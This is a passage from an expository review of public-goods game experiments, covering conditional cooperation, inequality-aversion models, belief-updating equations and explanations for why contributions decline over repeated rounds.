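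Eichenseer and Moser had 232 participants fill in the usual public-goods table and play a two-player game on the same day, half in each order. In the two-player game, each player could send or keep an endowment. If both sent it, each earned 20 points, and if both kept it, each earned 10. If only one sent it, the sender got nothing and the other player got 30.

Of the conditional cooperators in the two-player game, 93 percent were also conditional cooperators in the public-goods game, but so were 79 percent of all participants. The strength of people's responses is better evidence that they behave consistently across the two games. For each extra token that the others gave on average, those who had returned cooperation in the two-player game contributed 0.83 tokens more, and those who had always kept their endowment contributed 0.39 more.

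Free riders were harder to classify consistently. Among the 78 people who always kept their endowment in the two-player game, only 27 entered zeros throughout the public-goods table, while 44 were conditional cooperators there. Eichenseer and Moser suspect that the larger game confuses some selfish people, who then enter contributions that rise with those of others. If so, the strategy method undercounts free riders. The mismatch could also arise because the two-player game allows only all-or-nothing choices. A person willing to give back half of what others give cannot do so there and may keep everything. When Eichenseer and Moser sorted the same people by the cluster types, nearly 80 percent of the strong matchers returned cooperation in the two-player game, compared with half of the weak matchers. This would be expected if weak matchers had to choose between two options that did not suit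 them, though confused people might also look like weak matchers.

### Predicting what people do

A schedule is useful only if it helps predict what a person does when there is no table to fill in. Fischbacher and Gächter predicted each player's contribution from the player's schedule and belief about what others would contribute. According to Gächter and Marino Fages, this method worked round by round in the repeated game, and Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia found that it also worked well in one-shot games. Researchers now call it the ABC approach, for attitudes, beliefs and contributions.

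Gächter and Marino Fages had 2,136 participants fill in the contribution table and then play one ordinary round with the same group size and return, stating what they expected the others to contribute. Together, the tables and stated expectations predicted contributions in every condition, including the groups of 30.

The method also let them work out why people gave more when the return per token was higher. People's willingness to match others, as recorded in the tables, hardly changed, but they expected others to give more and gave more themselves in line with that expectation. However, for a given table, contributions responded more strongly to beliefs in larger groups and at higher returns, so the tables did not capture everything that influenced people's actual choices.

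## Why do people match others, and why do most give less?

A contribution schedule helps to predict what someone will give, but the prediction can fail when circumstances change if we don't know the person's reasons. For example, someone who matches others because she dislikes unequal earnings should stop once matching no longer evens them out, while someone who just copies the contributions she sees will continue.

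People may match others' contributions because they dislike unequal earnings, which economists call inequality aversion. They may also be repaying generosity with generosity and meanness with meanness (reciprocity), following a social norm, or settling on an amount near the number on the screen (anchoring). Some may be willing to give but afraid of being exploited, so they hold back when others do.

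A good explanation should also cover the shortfall below the others' average.

### What inequality aversion predicts

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known model of inequality aversion in 1999. Cheung worked out its predictions for a game with three players, and the same steps work for the standard game with four players and a return of 0.4. In the model, a player values an outcome at

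own earnings − α × (how far the others are ahead, on average) − β × (how far the others are behind, on average).

Both averages include all three other players, counting anyone who is not ahead as zero in the first and anyone who is not behind as zero in the second. α measures how much a player minds earning less than others, and β how much she minds earning more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β), and that β is at least 0 and below 1.

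The project pays everyone the same amount, so players' earnings differ only by what they kept. If one player gives 4 tokens and the other three each give 10, the first earns 6 points more than each of the others.

| Player gives | She earns | Each of the others earns | Value to her if β = 0.3 | Value to her if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 22 | 29 | 24 |
| 5 | 29 | 24 | 27.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

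Each token she holds back earns her 0.6 points but puts her one point further ahead of everyone else, which lowers her utility by β. She therefore gives 10 if β is above 0.6 and nothing if it is below 0.6. At exactly 0.6, she is indifferent among all contributions from 0 to 10. She never gives more than 10, because she would lose 0.6 points on each extra token and also fall behind the others.

The model therefore explains the two most common schedules, all zeros and exact matching. It does not explain people who give one token for every two that the others give, because it predicts that anyone who minds being ahead enough to give more will close the whole gap.

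### When the others give different amounts

Suppose instead that the others give 4, 10 and 16 tokens, which is still an average of 10. A player whose β is above 0.6 will again give the first four tokens, because each one reduces her lead over all three.

The fifth token still costs her 0.6 points. It reduces her lead over two of the players, which is worth two-thirds of β to her, but it also puts her behind the player who gave 4, which takes away a third of α. Since α is at least as large as β, the net benefit is at most a third of β, or less than 0.34 points. This is less than the 0.6 points she gives up, so she stops at 4. With α and β both at 0.9, for example, giving nothing is worth 23 points to her, giving 4 is worth 24.2 and giving 10 is worth 22.4.

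Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, an inequality-averse player matches the lowest contributor or gives nothing, whatever the others contribute. She therefore gives less than the average whenever the others give unequal amounts, and if even one of them gives nothing, so does she. She would match the others in full if they all gave the same, so greed does not explain her lower contribution.

This could explain part of the shortfall in the Zurich experiments, where participants saw only an average. A player who is unsure of the amounts behind it should raise her entry until the share of others she expects to have given less reaches (β − 0.6) / (α + β), which is always below one-fifth. If she expects contributions to be more spread out when the average is higher, her entries will rise steadily with the average but stay below it, as most schedules do.

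In the top row of the table, the average is 20, so all three players must have given everything or almost everything. An inequality-averse player who was only worried about a hidden free rider should therefore jump to about 20 in that row. An entry of 10 there needs a different explanation.

### What people do when they see each contribution

Cheung's experiment is a more direct test because his participants responded to the other players' individual contributions. With three players and a return of 0.5, a player should match the lower contributor if β is above 0.5. The table compares that prediction with the average contributions of the 41 conditional cooperators, from an earlier draft of Cheung's paper.

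| The other two give | Their average | Predicted for an inequality-averse player | Conditional cooperators gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.61 |
| 0 and 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.20 |
| 0 and 6 | 3 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.02 |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 2 | 2.49 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.83 |

The model correctly predicts that people contribute less when the others' contributions are further apart. But conditional cooperators gave more than the lower contributor in every case where the others' contributions differed, and less than the others in every case where the others gave equal amounts. Cheung estimated that they gave 0.55 points more for each extra point from the lower contributor and 0.28 more for each extra point from the higher one, whereas the model predicts increases of 1 and 0. The model better fits the 61 students who entered only zeros, since a low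 β would explain their choices.

Cheung points out that he did not design the experiment to test this model, and that other theories predict the same direction. Robert Sugden argued in 1984 that people feel obliged to give at least as much as the least generous of the others. He made an exception for anyone who would prefer everybody to give less than that, and Cheung thinks this exception could explain the shortfall among equals. But in a linear game, few people would qualify for the exception for financial reasons. In Cheung's version, each player earns 1.5 points when every player gives a token, so anyone who cares only about earnings would like everyone to give everything. Earlier tests of Sugden's rule also had mixed results. Cheung cites one, by Rachel Croson, in which the median of the others' contributions predicted behaviour better than the lowest.

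A social norm could produce the same pattern, as one of Cheung's referees suggested. If two people both give 4, they seem to agree on how much to give, but if one gives 2 and the other 6, they don't. This would fit Cheung's finding that the students who followed others most closely when contributions were equal were also the most discouraged by unequal ones.

### Removing the motives one at a time

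Katuščák and Miklánek used their four contribution tables to measure how much each motive contributes to matching. Each table removed one more reason to match. They analysed the entries of 191 students in Prague, who filled in the tables in varying order. The slope is the number of tokens the average participant added for each extra token shown in the table.

| The number shown in the table | Reasons to match that remain | Slope | Conditional cooperators |
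|---|---|---|---|
| Average chosen by the participant's own group | All | 0.495 | 57.6% |
| Group's average, with amounts copied from outsiders | All except reciprocity | 0.492 | 56.0% |
| Group's average, with amounts drawn by a computer | Inequality aversion, anchoring, confusion | 0.440 | 52.9% |
| Average of random numbers unrelated to the group | Anchoring, confusion | 0.322 | 40.8% |

The drop in the slope from one row to the next estimates the effect of the motive removed. Reciprocity accounted for almost none of the slope, following others' example for about a tenth, and inequality aversion for nearly a quarter. Nearly two-thirds of the slope remained when the number was meaningless.

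Participants who saw the meaningless number first responded to it even more strongly, with a slope of 0.473, so the response does not seem to come from people failing to notice that the last table was different after completing the other three. Katuščák and Miklánek then ran the first and last versions again with 60 new people in each, clearer instructions and a quiz. The new slopes were 0.475 and 0.282, so the response to a meaningless number was 59 percent as strong as the response to real contributions. Among those who answered every quiz question correctly, the slopes were 0.542 and 0.243, a ratio of 45 percent.

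Some participants may have guessed that the experimenters wanted to see them give more when others gave more. Using published estimates of how strongly people respond to such hints, Katuščák and Miklánek concluded that this could explain only a minor part of the result, a little over a fifth of the slope on their figures.

These results are hard to dismiss, but the exact shares depend on the design. Subtracting one slope from the next assumes that the motives simply add up. A person who would have matched out of reciprocity may match out of habit when reciprocity no longer applies, and her whole response is then counted as habit. Katuščák and Miklánek also set the return at 0.75 per token because they wanted many conditional cooperators. At that return, a player gives up 0.25 points per token, so a β above 0.25 is enough for her to match equal contributors. Inequality aversion should therefore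 have been easier to find than in the standard game, where β has to be above 0.6.

Other evidence suggests that reciprocity matters more. Bartosch and Mischkowski (2023), in *The Importance of Reciprocity*, recruited 521 people online for a game with four players and a return of 0.5, and measured the slope of each person's contribution table. Afterwards, they asked 253 of them how far they had wanted to reciprocate. The answers were strongly correlated with the slopes (r = 0.64), but a separate measure of inequality aversion, based on choices about dividing money with a stranger, was not (r = −0.07).

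The two studies measure different things. Participants in the second answered the question about reciprocity just after filling in a table in which their contributions rose with those of others. "I wanted to reciprocate" is a natural description of that pattern, whatever caused it. The measure of inequality aversion was also available only for the 318 people who had already shown concern for others in dividing the money, which leaves less variation to detect. The Prague design is better evidence about causes because it changed the situation. It can still miss people who reciprocate towards people in general, because that motive remains when the group's contributions are copied from outsiders.

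Bartosch and Mischkowski also found that about two-thirds of the people who had mostly favored themselves when dividing money (106 of 157) were conditional cooperators in the public-goods game, and only 27 were free riders. Perhaps many self-interested people cooperate once others have given. But anchoring would produce the same result, because the division task, unlike the public-goods game, did not show them anyone else's choice to copy.

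### Matching only when it helps

If people match others mostly because they are confused, they should keep matching even in games where it makes everyone worse off. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) tested this in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* by having 148 participants at the University of East Anglia fill in contribution tables for the standard game and three new games.

In one of the new games, the first token a player kept was worth £1.15, and each further token was worth 6p less than the one before, so the thirteenth was worth 43p and the fourteenth 37p. A token in the project still paid every member 40p, so a player who cared only about money would keep 13 tokens and contribute 7. If the others gave an average of 3 and she matched them, she would keep four more tokens, worth £1.12 in total, instead of earning £1.60 by contributing them. She would lose 48p, and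 each of the other players would lose £1.60. In another game, the most profitable contribution fell from 9 tokens to 4 as the others gave more, and in the third it rose from 4 to 11.

Forty of the 148 participants were strong matchers in the standard game. In the new games, their typical schedule matched the others' average contribution almost token for token when that average was above 7. When the others gave less, they typically chose the contribution that earned them the most. In the game where the most profitable contribution fell as the others gave more, their entries first fell and then rose, a pattern that copying the number in each row would not produce. Only four participants regularly made wasteful choices in all three games, and two of those were strong matchers.

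Inequality aversion does not explain this well either. When the others all give 3 in the game where 7 is the most profitable contribution, a player's seventh token earns her 3p more in the project than in her own account (40p instead of 37p), but puts her 37p further behind everyone else. Someone who matches exactly in the standard game must have a β of at least 0.6, and so an α of at least 0.6, which makes being 37p further behind as bad as losing at least 22p. She should therefore stop before the seventh token, but strong matchers typically contributed it.

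Fallucchi and colleagues prefer a model in which people feel bad about giving less than the norm set by the others' average, but do not mind giving more. The discomfort equals a weight, ρ (rho), times the square of the shortfall. In the standard game, a player who gives s tokens less than the others' average gains 0.6 × s and feels discomfort of ρ × s². If ρ is above 0.6, the discomfort of giving even one token less exceeds the gain, so she matches exactly. This explains the strong matchers in all four games.

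The model explains the weak matchers less well. For smaller values of ρ, a player does best by giving 0.3/ρ tokens less than the others' average, however much the others give. Fallucchi and colleagues estimate that ρ is between 0.015 and 0.03 for weak matchers. At 0.03, a player in the standard game would give nothing until the others averaged more than 10 tokens, and would then give 10 tokens less than their average. Weak matchers instead typically give about half of what the others give in every row. In two of the three new games, their schedules were hard to distinguish statistically from those of people who maximised their own earnings.

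The time participants spent on the control questions is some evidence that confusion does not explain matching. Strong matchers, weak matchers and own maximisers all took a little under two minutes on average, while the 22 people who tended to give about 10 of their 20 tokens whatever the others gave took 201 seconds. If misunderstanding the game made people copy the others, the matchers should have been the slowest group.

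This seems to contradict the Prague results, but both experiments can be right, because strong matchers were only 27 percent of Fallucchi and colleagues' participants, while the Prague slopes are averages over everyone. Fallucchi and colleagues also labelled every token with what it would earn in each account, which probably reduced confusion. They never showed anyone a meaningless number, so their strong matchers might have responded to one as well. The most likely explanation is that perhaps a quarter of people match deliberately, and that much of the weaker matching comes from people who are unsure what to do. Experiments in which people match computer players raise the same issue, and they are central to the dispute over why contributions fall.

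### Is the shortfall a bias?

None of these experiments shows that people who give less than others are making a mistake, or even tend to fool themselves, though the term "self-serving bias" suggests it. A conditional cooperator who enters 8 when the others give 10 may understand exactly what she is doing. She may feel some obligation to match but also want to keep some of the money, and 8 may balance the two. In the model that Fallucchi and colleagues prefer, a person with ρ at 0.15 would give two tokens less than the others and not regret it, so the shortfall would be a preference.

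Caution may also explain part of the shortfall. Cheung's conditional cooperators gave less when the others' contributions differed from one another, so some people who see only an average probably give less in case one of the others is a free rider.

Fear of exploitation seems to work differently. Bartosch and Mischkowski found that it was unrelated to the slope of people's contribution tables (r = 0.01), so fearful people followed others just as closely. But they entered lower contributions in the table on average (r = −0.27), and the correlation was stronger in the ordinary decision, where they did not know what the others would do (r = −0.43).

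Random error alone cannot explain the shortfall. If people meant to match exactly and sometimes entered the wrong number, they would give too much about as often as too little, except near the ends of the scale. In the 2001 experiment, conditional cooperators' entries were seldom above the others' average. But averages can exaggerate the shortfall. A group that is half exact matchers and half free riders has an average slope of 0.5, even though nobody in it gives half of what the others give. The Prague slope of 0.495 is also an average that includes free riders, as well as people who gave a fixed amount.

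Cheung's conditional cooperators, in the cases where the other two players gave equal amounts, are the best place to look for a shortfall that comes from neither caution nor averaging over free riders. When the others each gave 2, 4 or 6 points, the conditional cooperators gave 80, 76 and 80 percent as much. That share is fairly constant, whereas a penalty on the squared shortfall predicts a shortfall of a constant number of points. The figures are rough because there were only 41 conditional cooperators and they could choose only 0, 2, 4 or 6 points. Some of the shortfall may still be error, because a person who wants to match two players who each give all 6 points can only err downwards.

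## How does imperfect matching drive contributions down?

Fischbacher and colleagues conjectured the downward spiral in 2001. Fischbacher and Gächter could test it because their 140 Zurich students both filled in a contribution schedule and played ten ordinary rounds.

In three of the six sessions the students filled in the schedule before playing the ten rounds, and in the other three they filled it in afterward. Filling it in afterward is a harder test, because those students had just watched contributions fall. The order made no detectable difference. When the schedule came first, 14 students entered only zeros and 7 matched the others' contributions exactly. When it came last, 18 entered only zeros and 6 matched exactly.

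Overall, Fischbacher and Gächter counted 55 percent conditional cooperators, 23 percent free riders and 12 percent hump-shaped contributors. They could not classify the remaining 10 percent. (Fallucchi and colleagues later sorted the same data again and left 14 percent unclassified, which brought the conditional cooperators down to 51 percent.)

The results were similar in both orders, which suggests that a person's schedule stays the same over ten rounds of disappointing contributions, as the spiral requires. But the two orders involved different people, so the comparison would miss individual changes that cancelled out. *The stability of conditional cooperation* argues that beliefs alone cannot explain the decline, so schedules may also change during play.

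Students with steeper schedules followed their beliefs more closely in the ten rounds, although the rank correlation was a moderate 0.39.

### How beliefs change

A student in round one can only guess what the others will give. From round two on, she has her earlier guess and one more piece of information, what her group gave last time. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated how students combined the two:

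belief = 0.415 × (others' average contribution last round) + 0.569 × (own belief last round) + 0.118

Suppose a student expected the others to give 10 tokens and they gave 6. Her next belief is 0.415 × 6 + 0.569 × 10 + 0.118, or 8.3 tokens, a little over 40 percent of the way from what she expected to what she saw. Adjusting only partway makes sense in a game with strangers, since last round's three partners are a small sample of the people she could meet next.

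The two weights add up to 0.984, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, and the constant of 0.118 is indistinguishable from zero. A belief is therefore close to a weighted average of the last belief and the last observation. Beliefs fell by about 0.76 tokens a round, but the round number explained almost nothing once the researchers accounted for what students had believed and seen. The weights were also much the same in the first five rounds as in the last five.

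### How contributions follow beliefs

The second equation concerns what students did with their beliefs. It starts from the predicted contribution, which is the entry in a student's schedule for the belief she stated in that round. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated

contribution = 0.242 × (predicted contribution) + 0.666 × belief − 0.473

If students had followed their schedules exactly, the weight on the schedule would be 1, and the weight on belief and the constant would both be 0. The large weight on belief means that their contributions followed what they expected from the others more closely than their schedules implied. For a student who expects 8 tokens from the others and whose schedule lists a contribution of 4 in that case, the equation gives 0.97 + 5.33 − 0.47, or 5.8 tokens. This is more than the 4 she said she would give but less than the 8 she expects.

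The equation averages over very different people and explains only about a third of the variation in contributions. It fits some individuals badly. For example, it predicts that a free rider with zeros in every row would give 4.9 tokens at a belief of 8.

Some of the weak link between schedules and play came from the 10 percent of students whose schedules fitted no type, whom Fischbacher and Gächter regarded as confused. Without them, the weight on the schedule rises from 0.242 to 0.443 and the weight on belief falls to 0.545. The weight on the schedule also rises during the game, from 0.385 in the first five rounds to 0.614 in the last five, while the weight on belief falls from 0.582 to 0.376.

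Students at first contributed more than their schedules predicted, but later contributions were closer to the predictions. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some students may have contributed more early on to encourage others to cooperate.

### What the simulations isolate

Both equations could contribute to the decline. People might lower their beliefs too far, or give too little for the beliefs they have. To separate these possibilities, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the experiment six times, keeping the real sequence of groups and the real first-round contributions and beliefs, but changing how the players behaved after the first round.

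In three of the simulations, the players had naive beliefs: they expected the others to give the same amount as in the last round. In the other three, the players formed beliefs according to the estimated equation.

| How players contribute | Beliefs | What happens to contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Match their beliefs exactly | Naive | Stay at 8 tokens |
| Match their beliefs exactly | Estimated | Stay at about 8 tokens |
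| Follow their own schedules | Naive | Fall much faster than in the experiment |
| Follow their own schedules and beliefs, with the estimated weights | Estimated | Fall as in the experiment |
| All follow the same average schedule | Naive | Fall much faster, then level off |
| All follow the same average schedule | Estimated | Fall nearly as in the experiment, then level off |

A comparison of the first two rows shows that pessimism alone could not have caused the decline in contributions. If one ignores the constant in the belief equation and takes the sum of 0.984 literally, beliefs would drift down by at most 14 percent over nine rounds, whereas contributions fell by about three-quarters. Beliefs carry the decline from one round to the next, but a shortfall in contributions has to start it.

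The rows in which players follow their schedules show how the shortfall lowers contributions. With naive beliefs, contributions fall too quickly, because every player reacts in full to every disappointment. With the estimated beliefs, players keep some of their earlier optimism, which slows the fall to the pace seen in Zurich. In this version, regressing the real contributions on the simulated ones gives a slope of 1.002 and a constant close to zero.

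That fit is impressive but partly to be expected, because the researchers estimated the equations from the same ten rounds that they then simulated. The simulation shows that the two equations together reproduce the decline, but not that they would predict it in another group of students.

In the last two rows, all players have the same schedule. Contributions fell almost as they did when each player had their own, but stopped falling towards the end. Fischbacher and Gächter concluded from this that the mix of types matters surprisingly little.

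### The arithmetic of decline

Fischbacher and Gächter summarised all 140 schedules in one average schedule, contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average, which makes the decline easy to follow by hand. The matching slope, k, is how much more a player gives when the others' average rises by one (0.425 here), and the margin, a, is what she gives when they give nothing (0.956).

Suppose four players follow this rule with naive beliefs, and each gives 8 tokens in the first round. In round two each gives 0.956 + 0.425 × 8, or 4.4 tokens. Each then gives 2.8 in round three and 2.1 in round four. Contributions approach 1.7 tokens, the level at which each player gives as much as she sees the others give. This limit is a / (1 − k), and the distance to it is multiplied by k every round.

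Even a small shortfall compounds over the rounds. If k were 0.9 and a were zero, a group that started at 8 tokens would be down to 3.1 by round ten. If a were 0.8 tokens, the same group would stay at 8.

Real contributions fell more slowly than the average schedule implies, for two reasons that the equations capture. Students changed their beliefs gradually, and they gave more than their schedules implied while beliefs were high. Fischbacher and Gächter did not combine the two equations for identical players, but the calculation needs only their estimates. Putting the average schedule into the contribution equation gives

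contribution = 0.242 × (0.956 + 0.425 × belief) + 0.666 × belief − 0.473 = 0.769 × belief − 0.24

Since the players are identical, this is also what each of them sees the others give. Putting it into the belief equation gives

next belief = 0.415 × (0.769 × belief − 0.24) + 0.569 × belief + 0.118 = 0.888 × belief + 0.02

Beliefs therefore shrink by about 11 percent a round. They fall by 9.6 percent because players give roughly 23 percent less than the others expected, and beliefs move 41.5 percent of the way towards what players see. The remaining 1.6 percent arises because the two weights in the belief equation add up to slightly less than 1.

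The table compares both calculations with the straight line that Fischbacher and Gächter fitted to the students' contributions. The combined equations start from a belief of 10 tokens, about where the trend in the students' own beliefs begins.

| Round | Average schedule, naive beliefs | Combined equations | Line fitted to the students' contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
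| 3 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The combined equations come close even though they ignore every difference between people. They also imply that students gave more than their schedules at beliefs above about 3.5, and less at beliefs below that. At a belief of 10, for example, the average schedule implies 5.2 tokens and the combined equation implies 7.4.

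### Does the decline need free riders?

Fischbacher and Gächter claim that contributions would fall even without free riders, and that free riders only speed up the decline. But a single free rider can also drive contributions down in a group of perfect matchers. In a fixed group with one free rider, three players might each give exactly what the others gave on average in the last round. If the three start by giving 8 tokens each, each of them sees contributions of 8, 8 and 0, an average of 5.3, and gives 5.3 in round two. They give 3.6 in round three and 0.2 by round ten. Their contributions shrink by a third every round, although none of them tries to give less than the others.

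If these three players formed beliefs according to the Zurich equation, their beliefs would fall by about 15 percent a round, compared with 11 percent for four identical imperfect matchers. In a noisy experiment with ten rounds, those two declines would look much alike, so we need the players' schedules as well as the falling average to tell whether a group has one free rider or four people who each hold back a little.

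The simulation with identical players doesn't settle whether contributions would fall without free riders. Contributions fall in it even though no player is a free rider, but every player follows the average schedule, which is lower because it includes the free riders' zeros.

As a rough correction, if 23 percent of the schedules are all zeros, the other 77 percent must have an average slope of 0.425 / 0.77 = 0.55 and an average margin of 0.956 / 0.77 = 1.24. Contributions from four players with that schedule and naive beliefs would fall from 8 tokens to 4.4 by round three and settle at 2.8. The claim still holds, but free riders both speed up the decline and lower the point at which it stops, from 2.8 tokens to 1.7.

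In a 2008 version of their paper, Fischbacher and Gächter cite four experiments that grouped high contributors together and free riders together, and note that this largely stabilised contributions. This does not necessarily contradict their conclusion, because sorting people by how much they give not only keeps free riders out but also brings together the strongest matchers and probably raises their expectations of one another. On average, the Zurich students who were not free riders would still have let contributions decline, but a group made up only of exact matchers would not.

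### Optimists and pessimists

Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and Smith (2017), in *Belief heterogeneity and contributions decay among conditional cooperators in public goods games*, found that conditional cooperators can start with very different beliefs, some optimistic and some so pessimistic that they can be mistaken for free riders. They argue that these differences can add to the decline in contributions caused by self-serving bias and free riders.

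Differences in belief alone are not enough to drive contributions down. Suppose four people play together, and each gives exactly what she expects the others to give on average. Two expect 14 tokens and two expect 2, so they give 14, 14, 2 and 2, an average of 8. If each then gives the average she saw from the other three, the optimists drop to 6 and the pessimists rise to 10, so the group average is still 8.

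They do not cancel out if people react more strongly to disappointment. Smith (2014), in *On the Dynamics of Contributions and Beliefs in Repeated Public Good Games*, cites a study by Ashley and colleagues in which people who had given more than their group's average tended to cut back, while those who had given less kept giving roughly the same amount. In the example, the optimists would drop to 6 and the pessimists would stay at 2, halving the average to 4.

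Smith checked this idea with data from 64 people who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with 10 lab dollars each per round. The more a group's contributions differed, the more its average fell in the next round, by an additional 0.14 dollars for each extra dollar of standard deviation. Changes in average beliefs did not significantly predict changes in average contributions. He found the same effect of unequal contributions in several other data sets, including Fischbacher and Gächter's. The effect fits the account by Chaudhuri and colleagues, but it fits a group with a free rider just as well, because free riders also make contributions unequal.

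Smith also questions whether beliefs drive contributions as strongly as the Zurich equation suggests. People who intend to give a lot may state high beliefs because they assume that others are like them. A simple regression on his data implied that a player gave 0.77 dollars more for every extra dollar she expected from the others. When he used earlier beliefs and the others' earlier contributions to isolate the effect of beliefs, the estimate fell to 0.39 dollars. He also estimated that giving a dollar more raised a player's belief by 0.15 dollars.

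The Zurich weight of 0.666 on belief may therefore overstate the causal effect of beliefs on contributions, which would also affect the 11 percent calculation that relies on it. Smith also found that a player's contributions did not help forecast her beliefs a round ahead, nor her beliefs her contributions, and concluded that the two decline together. The spiral explanation could still hold, because it depends on players adjusting their beliefs to what the other players gave in the previous round, and Smith's model keeps that link.

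### Selfish players who give early

In the spiral, selfish players give nothing from the start, and conditional cooperators gradually reduce their contributions in response. Ambrus and Pathak (2010), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, instead propose a model in which selfish players contribute at first because it is profitable, and contributions fall when it stops being profitable.

The model has two kinds of player, and everyone knows which kind each player is. Selfish players want to earn as much as possible over the whole game. Reciprocal players aim for a contribution that rises with what the others have given and with what they expect them to give now. A selfish player contributes early because this leads the reciprocal players to give more later. Contributing earns her less as fewer rounds remain, so she gives most at the beginning and nothing in the last round. The reciprocal players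 foresee this and also give generously until the selfish players stop.

Ambrus and Pathak prove that, under five assumptions about reciprocal players, the game almost always has only one equilibrium, in which contributions never rise from one round to the next. They admit that the assumptions are strong, and one is that reciprocal players repay contributions even from people they know to be selfish.

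Ambrus and Pathak's experiments in Boston used the standard payoffs, so a token pays for itself only if it leads the others to give at least 1.5 more. In groups that had already played ten rounds together, a player gave 0.73 tokens more in round two for each extra token in the others' average in round one. One player's extra token raises that average by a third of a token for each of the other three, so together they give 0.73 tokens more, about half of what the first player needs to break even. If the effect stayed that strong in later rounds, the token would pay for itself after three rounds. Ambrus and Pathak expect an effect in later rounds but did not estimate it, because by then each player's contributions depend on everyone's earlier ones.

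Other evidence also favours their account. Before the main game, they sorted participants by how much each returned when a partner gave them money. Those who had returned nothing made their last contribution in round 5.2 on average, and those who had returned about as much as they received made theirs in round 7.4. The model predicts this order, though the spiral could also produce it.

The other finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that contributions fall because players are repeatedly disappointed by others. Ambrus and Pathak asked 16 experienced players to forecast the others' contributions before a new set of ten rounds. On average they forecast 10.9 tokens in round one, 7.1 in round five and 2.2 in round ten. The actual averages were 10.4, 4.8 and 1.6. Eleven of the 16 expected the others to give nothing in round ten, yet those eleven gave more than half of their tokens on average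 in round one. Experienced players seem to expect cooperation to end, but still cooperate in the early rounds.

The investment motive should be weak among strangers, so it cannot be the main reason for the decline in Zurich. Chaudhuri (2018) offers some support for treating partners and strangers separately in *Belief Heterogeneity and the Restart Effect in a Public Goods Game*. He interrupted and restarted a game with 188 students in Auckland. Among partners who had not stated beliefs, contributions jumped from 22 percent of the endowment to 68 percent after the first restart. Contributions among strangers did not jump significantly.

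Ambrus and Pathak point out that a restart gives selfish players new rounds in which contributing early can encourage others to contribute later. But Chaudhuri's students also became more optimistic after a restart, and those who were initially optimistic raised their contributions the most. Among partners, it is therefore hard to tell whether contributions rise after a restart because of this kind of investment or because of renewed optimism.

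### Taking away the feedback

If contributions fall because people see others give less than expected, they should stop falling when people can't see what others give. Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Selfish-biased conditional cooperation* with 36 students in Bari. They played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, with a return of 0.5 per token, and guessed in each round what their partners would give. Half learned after every round what their partners had contributed and what they themselves had earned, while the other half learned nothing until the end.

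| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in round one | 35.2% | 39.2% |
| Average contribution, all rounds | 24.4% | 41.4% |
| Guess about partners, round one | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| Average guess, all rounds | 32.6% | 51.0% |

All figures are percentages of the endowment. Contributions and guesses fell in the groups with feedback and stayed roughly level in the groups without it.

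In both halves of the experiment, students gave less than they expected from their partners, by 8.3 percentage points with feedback and 9.6 points without it. Without feedback, they could keep doing this for ten rounds because they never found out that the others were doing the same. Holding back therefore makes contributions fall only if people also see what others gave.

The experiment is also evidence against early investment as the main cause. A selfish player without feedback has no reason to give anything, since her partners will never know. Under that explanation, contributions should have started higher in the groups with feedback, but they did not. Longer thought alone does not explain the decline either, because students without feedback also had ten rounds to work out the selfish strategy and kept giving.

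Neugebauer and colleagues found that, even with feedback, the students kept overestimating their partners' contributions by about the same amount in late rounds as in early ones. Since people give according to what they expect, this error keeps contributions higher, and the researchers think the decline would otherwise have been steeper. The slow updating in Zurich has the same effect.

The evidence is thin, with only 18 students in each half and six groups in the half with feedback. The difference in average contributions is just significant at the 5 percent level. The design also does not rule out an important rival explanation, payoff-based learning. Students without feedback did not see their earnings either, so they could not have learned from experience that giving less pays more, and this explanation also predicts that their contributions would stay level.

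## Do contributions fall because people react to others or because they learn the game?

In the first round of a public-goods game, a player who misunderstands the payoffs looks just like one who wants to cooperate, because both put tokens into the project. Both are likely to give less by round ten. The cooperator gives less because the others contributed less than she hoped, while the confused player does so because she has noticed that she earns more when she keeps her tokens, which is called payoff-based learning.

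Contributions recovered for a while when James Andreoni restarted his 1988 experiment by surprise, which seemed to be evidence against learning as the cause of the decline. In a 1995 paper, he examined whether cooperation in these games comes from kindness or confusion. In 2002, Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban studied the same question by giving participants computers as partners, a control that researchers still use. A computer gains nothing from a contribution, so a wish to help others cannot explain what people give to it.

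According to Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, early estimates were that about half of participants were confused, whereas later estimates using contribution tables were 4 to 10 percent. Much of the dispute since then has been about that gap. Most of the recent evidence for confusion comes from the University of Lausanne, where Maxwell Burton-Chellew works.

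### Starting again

*The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic* (2022) replicates Andreoni's result and adds two variations. In one, players could not see each other's contributions, and contributions did not recover after the restart. In the other, players knew their partners were computers programmed to replicate human decisions, and contributions still recovered.

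The first variation removes any reason to give early as an investment, because people can't respond to contributions they can't see. That fits the selfish players in Ambrus and Pathak's model. It is weaker evidence against conditional cooperators, who could work out that the others also have no reason to make a fresh start unseen, and so lower their expectations.

The recovery with computers is harder to explain by social motives. But it does not prove that the players never understood the payoffs, because a new start may raise contributions by itself. Brandts, Rott and Solà (2015, *Not just like starting over*) point out that landmarks such as a new week or a new season can make people feel they are beginning again.

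### Matching computers

In 2016, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had participants fill in the Zurich contribution table for a group of computers. The mix of types was statistically equivalent to the mix found among people, but the sample was small and the comparison data came from other researchers' experiments. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) describes a larger test, in which 845 participants in Lausanne filled in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers.

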